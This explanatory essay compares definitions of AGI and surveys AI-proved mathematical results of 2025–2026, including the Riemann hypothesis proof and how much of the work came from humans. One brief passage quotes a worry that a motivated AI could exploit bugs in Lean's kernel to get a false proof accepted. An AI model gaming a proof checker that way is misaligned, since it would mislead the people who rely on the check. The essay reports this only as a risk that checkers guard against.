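Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by analyzing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The test covers ten of these abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. It leaves out physical abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in one standard version of the theory that are missing from the ten.

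They scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
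| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are too old to describe the systems behind the proofs of 2026, but they show how little research mathematics can add to a system's score under this definition. The mathematics tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2% each. GPT-5 already had full marks on them in 2025, so a later version could prove the Riemann hypothesis without gaining any points for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced problems also call for on-the-spot reasoning, but GPT-5 was missing 3 points there, so even a proof that earned all of them would raise its total only to 60%.

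Christian Szegedy, who co-authored the paper defining AGI by ten abilities, had earlier written that a system able to learn virtually any area of mathematics would be a convincing demonstration of AGI. Someone can hold both views without contradiction by believing that only a system with all ten abilities could learn the whole of mathematics. That belief is a claim about which abilities occur together, and the definition provides no evidence for it.

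Now take a system that is perfect in mathematics and gets half marks in everything else. It scores 10% + 9 × 5% = 55%. That is very close to GPT-5, which had full marks in mathematics and 47 of the other 90 points, though spread much less evenly. The total seems low for a system that may be the best mathematician in the world, and one might blame the equal weights. If mathematics has weight *w* and the other abilities share the rest, the score is

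*w* + (1 − *w*)/2 = 1/2 + *w*/2.

Raising the weight of mathematics from 10% to 50% lifts the system's score to 75%. The score would reach 90% if mathematics had a weight of 80%, and 100% only if nothing else counted. So the choice of weights can make the system seem much closer to AGI without changing whether it has reached it.

The weights also depend on how one divides the mind into abilities. The standard list that the 2026 paper uses treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which doubles their weight. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Neither score is uniquely correct, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable.

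They are more worried about adding up the scores at all. They write that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If a system were only as good as its worst ability, the imaginary mathematician would score 50% and GPT-5 would score zero. Zero seems too low for GPT-5, which was plainly useful, but a simple total is too high. They advise reporting the whole profile of scores, which is clearly right for a mathematics specialist, since a total of 55% hides its strength in mathematics.

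The definition is useful for settling arguments because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, psychologists chose the list of abilities before anyone had an AI system to grade, so a system can't pass by excelling at only a favorable selection of them. But the paper also finds that the definition doesn't require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, or make clear whether performance in response to a person's prompts is enough.

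### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He thinks a list of the skills a system already has does not measure its intelligence. By his definition, a system is more intelligent if it can become good at less familiar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less experience.

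Chollet does not count skill itself as intelligence because developers can put it into a program. They can write in their own knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or supply practically unlimited examples. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one and using its response. With enough examples, the program could master any video game, but it would be useless at everything else. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning new skills across a broad range of tasks.

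Chollet's definition rules out treating a proof as sufficient regardless of what went into it, but it doesn't reject the theorem test entirely. A system trained against a proof checker may have worked through far more problems than any mathematician could. However, Chollet's imaginary program could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no sufficiently similar proof for it to copy. Chollet considers both how much experience a system has had and how different the task is from that experience, and a problem that nobody could solve for 167 years is presumably very different. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity for this proof, so on Chollet's definition it could count for a lot or a little.

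The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure efficiency directly. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has puzzles made of colored grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the newer test. According to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December.

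Some of that progress may have come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the next test, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or design. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is the code ARC puzzles use, though the prompt had not mentioned it. So even a test designed to defeat practice was open to it, largely because a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics.

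ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The games use no words or numbers and are meant to differ from existing games and from one another. The official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private. To score a level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human makes by the number the machine makes, and squares the result. If the human needs 10 moves and the machine needs 20, the machine gets (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

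| Date | Test | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Four leading models | 0.1% to 0.5% | |
| August 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

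The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from The Decoder, those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, as reported in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* questions the higher figure, which came from the adapted setup. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the higher figure seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, and a human player also remembers some unwritten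 thoughts from one move to the next.

On the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The result looks less impressive when cost is considered, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $18. Counting moves also leaves out what the model learned in training, which should count under Chollet's definition.

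The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" because of a 99.9% score on ARC Prize's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that score among the model's achievements, next to 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the test's games are narrow in format and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also says that a future AGI should be able to solve them on the standard setup. In its view, then, a full score on that setup is necessary for AGI, and GPT-6.2 Astra has not yet achieved one.

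The ARC result still makes it harder to dismiss a great proof as a product of training in an ideal field. In the spring of 2026 the foundation argued that AI models could reason well only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, such as programming, and that efficient adaptation to new situations was "still well outside our reach". A model has since learned dozens of unfamiliar games faster than people do. The games do give exact feedback, though, so neither result shows that a machine can handle work where nobody can say precisely what success is.

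### Economic value and levels

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which in effect weights each ability by what people will pay for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues object that earning power isn't intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions. Proofs themselves hardly count under OpenAI's definition, though the ability behind them could count a good deal if it also made a system better at engineering or finance. Even then, the engineering and finance work would meet the definition, not the proofs.

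In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on two separate grades. One is for how well a system performs, measured against percentiles of human performance, and the other is for how wide a range of tasks it can do. Two grades describe a system that specializes in mathematics better than a single score does, because the system can get the top grade for performance and still be narrow. Further success in mathematics does not raise its grade for breadth.

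### The argument from correlated abilities

None of this would worry someone who thinks that different mental abilities occur together, as they largely do in people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He called the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence, and *Universal Intelligence* notes that some psychologists equate intelligence with *g*.

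If abilities correlate, one hard test can stand in for many. Suppose scores in mathematics and in some unrelated skill have a correlation of 0.5. Someone three standard deviations above average in mathematics (about one person in 740) should on average be one and a half above average in the other skill, ahead of about 93% of people. This is why an employer might sensibly hire a mathematician for a job that involves no mathematics. The test is cheap and hard to fake, and it predicts a lot. On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is like an extreme score on the best single test available, and would be strong evidence of other abilities but not a guarantee.

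Chollet explains why skill at one task is evidence of general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill in some other way, and then the skill isn't evidence of general ability. Before Deep Blue, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess calls for in human players, including planning and several kinds of learning, but Deep Blue won without most of them.

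Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who do well on one sporting test tend to do well on others, because running, swimming and climbing all depend on the same heart and lungs. But this correlation is a fact about human bodies, and it need not hold for machines such as motorcycles, which can outrun any sprinter but can't swim.

Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests assume the person taking them isn't just a collection of special methods for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe with people, and even with apes, but a programmer could write a computer program that is just such a collection. The program might get a respectable score while being nearly useless for anything else.

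A defender can reply that the abilities of today's models, unlike Deep Blue's, do correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, and by Ren and colleagues, who found in 2024 that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used in their initial training. Models that are better at mathematics than older ones have usually been better at law and programming too.

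A correlation across models doesn't tell us what happens when a developer improves one ability on purpose. Ten models of increasing size might each be better than the last at both mathematics and law, because size helps with both. If the developer then greatly improves the tenth model's mathematics through extra practice against a proof checker, a prediction of its legal ability based on the pattern in the other nine will probably be too high, because the extra mathematical ability didn't come from size. Finding out whether such practice also helps with law requires experiments on transfer, the carrying over of ability from one field to another. Abilities can differ widely even within a single system. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

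We also have less need to infer general ability from a single test with AI models than with people. An employer relies on one test because trying a candidate at a hundred jobs would take years, but developers can copy a model and try it at a hundred jobs in an afternoon. We already know that Claude can write essays and software because we have seen it do so. The proof adds evidence of how capable it can be in at least one field, which a broad set of moderately hard tests would miss. A hard test in one field and easier tests in many fields measure different things, so it makes sense to use both.

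### Rejecting the term

Some researchers think the word "general" is the problem and that the field should stop aiming at AGI. Papers often use the word without specifying which meaning they intend. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in writing on machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in, and how it performs on unseen data. They use the term "generality debt" for the habit of building something flexible to put off deciding what it is for.

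They don't think a mathematical formula avoids the problem. They criticize work on universal intelligence for presenting a choice as neutral when it depends on what people value. Leike and Hutter's result gives them some support, since the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose. They also fear that ARC encourages companies to chase high scores for publicity. They would like researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. Proving theorems would be a good goal of this kind, and nobody would need to ask whether it amounted to AGI.

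Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that people are general. They argue that evolution fitted us to a limited range of tasks, and that we feel general only because we can't see the tasks outside it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is bad at chess by the standard of a modern chess program. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

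They are probably right about the sliver, and Chollet agrees that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. But this is a weak objection to AGI as most people use the term, because an AI with abilities as broad as a human's would be extraordinary even if humans are narrow by some broader standard. Their complaint is mostly that "general" is the wrong word, as they admit, though they think the wrong word can mislead a whole field about what to aim for.

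One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet would. They also expect specialized systems to beat general ones, because a system with limited resources does better if it doesn't spread them over unrelated tasks. So they would not see it as a failure if a system excelled at mathematics but could not plan a wedding. But their definition depends on which tasks are "important", and they offer no way to decide that, just as Simon in 1958 offered no way to decide which theorems were important.

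## What AI systems have proved, and how much of the work was theirs

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from school contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis. By the companies' own accounts, people gave Claude more help with the Riemann hypothesis than they had given the models behind several earlier results.

The human share of a result is the part that came from people, who may choose the problem, supply the strategy, or select and correct the AI's output. Theorems that anyone can look up don't count toward the human share, since human authors depend on them too.

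### Contest problems and research lemmas

Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned their gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by getting full marks on five of the six problems. Neither solved the sixth. Former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the contest's own coordinators graded Google's. People supplied the problems. Both companies said their systems worked within the contest's time limit.

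In early 2026, the First Proof experiment tested AI on research mathematics. Its 11 organizers took ten lemmas (intermediate steps toward larger theorems) from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models had proved two of the ten in the organizers' advance tests. During the week, amateurs and professionals solved one more by linking public models into networks in which they checked one another's work for mistakes. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five, and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to prove six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Between them, the two companies solved perhaps eight, at least in part.

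Nobody outside these companies could say why they did so much better than the public. They may have had stronger models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention". For the second round, the organizers insisted on running the models themselves so they would not have to rely on such statements.

People can also contribute by sorting good proofs from bad ones. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs. Some of the bad proofs cited a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, and others hid a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Finding the good proof among them is part of the work. A formal check in Lean removes most of this sorting, which is one reason the human share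 became easier to judge later in the year.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the answer Erdős expected.

A row of points spaced 1 apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Finer grids do better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point in the middle of the grid has 12 others at distance 1. Four of them are 5 steps away along the grid lines, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair belongs to two points, so this gives about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives each point 36 such neighbors, and so about 18*n* pairs. By making the grid finer as *n* grows, Erdős got about

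*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a fixed positive number. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward 0 as *n* grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that the best possible exponent also approaches 1. Mathematicians had proved only that it can't stay above 4/3.

The model showed that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement matters only for enormous values of *n*. If *C* were 0.1, for example, Erdős's grids would have the larger exponent until *n* had about 550 digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so any fixed δ above 0 refutes it.

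The construction treats points as complex numbers. Two points are 1 apart if their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4*i*)/5 does. Erdős's grids consist of fractions whose numerators are Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. Allowing larger denominators produces more differences of absolute value 1. The model instead kept the denominators within a fixed limit and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Numbers in these systems correspond to points in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects a chosen set of those points onto a plane, preserving the unit distances.

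Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences of number systems exist. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, in which nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, identifies the use of ever larger systems as a new ingredient here. People had thought of trying such systems before, but perhaps most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look hard for a counterexample.

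People contributed little to the proof itself. According to a footnote in the *Remarks*, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's questions, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The nine mathematicians could vouch for the proof, but had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model came to write it. They quote a line from the model's reasoning, "Number fields deserve a closer look", which at least suggests that the central idea came up while the model was working.

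Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Timothy Gowers, who noted that the model had used some highly nontrivial human mathematics but thought that nobody should credit the solution itself to a human.

### Results from August and September

In August 2026 Anthropic published a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic says Claude was originally asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not, but it found this lesser result along the way, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of the company's mathematicians, studied how the work related to earlier results, while Claude and a third member of staff produced a Lean version.

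The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and attributes the argument to Claude alone. It also says that Jarred Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". "Guided" could mean anything from telling the model to keep going to choosing which of its ideas to pursue.

In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth flow of fluid in three dimensions always stays smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI released both a written proof and a formal one. The announcement led to a quarrel over credit with Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been working on their own proof. Williams writes that OpenAI drew criticism for allegedly bullying them. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, on the same day that Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann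 hypothesis.

The dispute affects how much of the work counts as human because an approach to the problem already existed. If OpenAI's model had only public information, the human share is small, however much the proof owes to the literature. But a tip about which approach was close to working would have helped a great deal. Mathematicians spend much of their time on approaches that fail, and they can use a reliable report that a rival is nearly finished to decide where to look.

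A paper's byline doesn't settle how much of the work an AI did. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed its mathematical results as a company since May, and that a spokesperson explained the lack of names on one paper by calling it "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration that reserves authorship for humans, points out that authorship has traditionally covered several things, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions afterward. A model can do the first two without the others, so a byline that covers them all is weak evidence of who had the idea.

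### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. Williams counts 706 significant results, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. The number of problems is more useful because many problems had more than one paper. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and special cases of another 27%.

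OpenAI described its method only briefly. It said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much computing would cost between $100 and $1,000. They add that this amount rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

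A single prompt can be one sentence or ten pages of expert advice. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, readers have to trust that the prompt contained the problem and no hints about the solution. That is plausible, if only because OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and writing expert advice for that many would have been a huge job. The model succeeded, wholly or partly, on about 9% of them.

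People at OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and decided which answers to release. How much work that decision involved depends on how they checked the answers. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete formal proof. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most did not come from searching for a single object with some desired property.

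One of the most important results in the release was an exception to OpenAI's account of its method. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. A 199-page paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region along each edge, which narrows as the imaginary part grows in size.

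The new bound means that the usual estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this to about the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the bound on the error would fall from 10²¹ to 10¹². Lean has checked the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it, unlike other recent AI proofs.

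Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI said this result did not come from the standard procedure. They take this to mean it used far more than three hours of computing. It could also mean that people helped more, so the claim about single prompts doesn't show that a model can prove a theorem of this importance alone.

AI models also solved a famous problem in theoretical computer science that year. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. The statement concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, either one has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ terms when written out in full, but a shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The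 theorem implies that no comparable shortcut, built from additions and multiplications, works for the permanent as tables get larger. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in the field, "for now".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and also its generalized version for a family of functions related to the zeta function. These functions describe, for example, how evenly the primes divide among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

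*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of a significant result, but the Lean and Mathlib communities checked Alpöge's 17-million-line proof in about a day. They wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib's terms, and two independent programs confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The proof checkers ran on an exported copy that could not execute anything, in case the source files contained malicious code.

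*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The remaining worry was that Lean itself might be flawed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the announcement that bugs in Lean's kernel had in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. He still bet that the proof would stand, because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. The Lean communities soon had a better reason to trust it, because two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false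 proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks the next day.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps, which are roughly as follows.

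1. Add up the primes and their powers up to *x*, with suitable weights, and subtract the total that theory predicts. On certain stretches of the number line, which can start as far out as one likes, the surplus never rises much above the square root of *x*.
2. If zeta had a zero with a real part *r* greater than 1/2, it would make the surplus swing up and down by about *x*^*r*. For large *x* that would break through the ceiling from the first step, so there is no such zero.
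3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who gave a new proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated at least ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions, so more repeats give a tighter limit.

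Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead use a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift stands in for one more degree of multiplicity.

In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints at length, Alpöge says that he had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and that he guided it to the right real situation in which to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is Claude's suggestion to use a chain of about √*X* theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, which he expects will astonish other mathematicians. He says there were tens of such moments. He also says that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof depends on, and that Claude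 was the expert there.

A model from a rival company, OpenAI, also contributed. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released an argument involving a determinant, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Alpöge says he immediately recognized the OpenAI argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. If so, one of the most valuable human contributions was recognizing how a model's published result could be used.

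This account comes from one participant, Alpöge. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that he may have garbled the parts he understands least. He works for the company that sells Claude, which could lead him to exaggerate its role, but he had also hoped since his student days to prove the hypothesis himself, which could lead him to understate it. A full record of the conversations would be better evidence than his memory of them.

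Alpöge said he released only Lean code because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and he called such a document an unreadable travesty. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge described the figure as a joke a few days later. He had made the text as long as he could, and Landymore gives the true length as 60,000 pages. Readers can infer little about the proof from either length, as Sernau's shorter version shows. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, also with help from AI. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

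### Marcus's argument from the human guide

Marcus argues that Claude is not an AGI because Alpöge guided it. This conclusion follows if Claude needed that guidance and an AGI would not have.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly good. Alpöge did more than enter a single prompt and wait for an answer. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time", and Quanta Magazine also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer also supports the premise.

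But it is easier to show that Alpöge helped than that Claude could not have found the proof without him. Between the summer and November, OpenAI published the determinant argument, and Anthropic may have had a stronger model by then. Someone could test whether Alpöge's help was necessary by giving the same model the problem and the literature up to October, without his help, and running it many times. Because the proof is now public, the model's training would have to have ended before 20 November, and it would have to run without internet access.

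The results with less guidance limit what can be concluded from the argument. If OpenAI's accounts are right, its models went from a stated problem to a research-level proof without human guidance, once in May and then hundreds of times in October. That would mean AI systems don't need a guide for mathematical research in general. They may still need one for the hardest problems, just as a graduate student who can prove a modest theorem alone may need an adviser's help with a harder one. Marcus can accept all of this, since his condition is only necessary, not sufficient.

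The first premise has a different problem, because human mathematicians also need help from each other. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor's help, and nobody concluded that Wiles lacked general intelligence. Alpöge also seems to have needed Claude's help.

A defender of Marcus could answer that Wiles's helper was also human, so humans proved Fermat's Last Theorem without outside help. If Claude could do everything people can, a second copy of Claude could have done what Alpöge did, and no human would have been needed.

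This version of the argument is much better, but it sets a very high standard, because only a handful of people could have done what Alpöge did. If an AGI has to match the best human in every field, then Claude's need for help from one of the world's more capable number theorists shows that it falls short. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AGI has to match a well-educated adult, and by that standard the argument would need other evidence of Claude's shortcomings. Marcus also argues that the method relied on formal checking, which most other fields lack. That argument would be just as strong if Claude had worked alone.

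### A scale of human share

The scale below sorts results into five levels by what people supplied before there was a proof to check. The common labels "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" are too coarse to distinguish the Riemann proof from the four-color theorem.

| Level | What people supplied | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, not even the question | None of the results described here |
| 1 | The question | Olympiad problems (2025); Aletheia's First Proof answers; unit distance; most of the October release |
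| 2 | The question, and preparation or guidance that stopped short of the main argument | Robbins problem (1996); Claude's August result |
| 3 | Some of the central ideas | Riemann hypothesis |
| 4 | The whole strategy, leaving the machine to carry it out | Four-color theorem (1976) |

Most of the placements at level 1 rest on what the companies say about their own models. If an October prompt contained a hint, its result belongs at level 2 or higher. The Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP proofs, and the paper on the zeros above 7/8, could belong at level 1 or level 2, depending on what people told the models. First Proof's second round requires the organizers to run the models themselves, which is the obvious way to find out what the models were told in future cases.

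The scale measures only how much humans helped. The Riemann proof had more human help than an olympiad solution but is far harder, so a ranking by human share alone would absurdly place it below the olympiad solution. A more informative measure would be the hardest problem that a system has solved at each level. At level 1 that may be the unit distance conjecture, or a result from October that experts have yet to assess. At level 3 it is the Riemann hypothesis. The difference in difficulty between the two roughly indicates how much Alpöge added.

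### The old criteria against the results

Simon's forecast has come true, decades late, if "discover" means finding a proof. The unit distance result meets that definition, since a model found the proof by itself and leading mathematicians consider the theorem important. If the machine must also think of the statement, the best candidate is probably Claude's August result. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a different theorem instead. Number theorists will have to judge whether that theorem is important enough.

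The Leibniz Prize required that the theorem be worthy of a major prize and that the computer be more than a "mere auxiliary". The Riemann hypothesis easily meets the first condition. The committee said a new technique would meet the second, and according to Alpöge, Claude supplied at least part of such a technique.

The evidence on the more recent proposals is mixed. Szegedy's condition is that a system be able to learn to reason in virtually any area. Leech and colleagues note that the October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, which is some evidence that the model meets this condition. But a 9% success rate on open problems doesn't establish how well the model reasons in each area, though few human experts would do better outside their own. It is harder to assess whether the proofs contain new concepts, and no one can assess this for the Riemann proof until people can read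 it.

| Criterion | Most relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 forecast, if "discover" means finding a proof | Unit distance | Met, decades after the deadline |
| 1958 forecast, if the machine must also think of the statement | Claude's August result | Disputed, because its importance is unclear |
| Leibniz Prize rules | Riemann hypothesis | Met in substance, though there is no conventional paper and no longer a prize |
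| Olympiad gold medal, in ordinary language | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Met |
| IMO Grand Challenge as written, with formal statements and formal proofs | The same two systems | Unmet by either |
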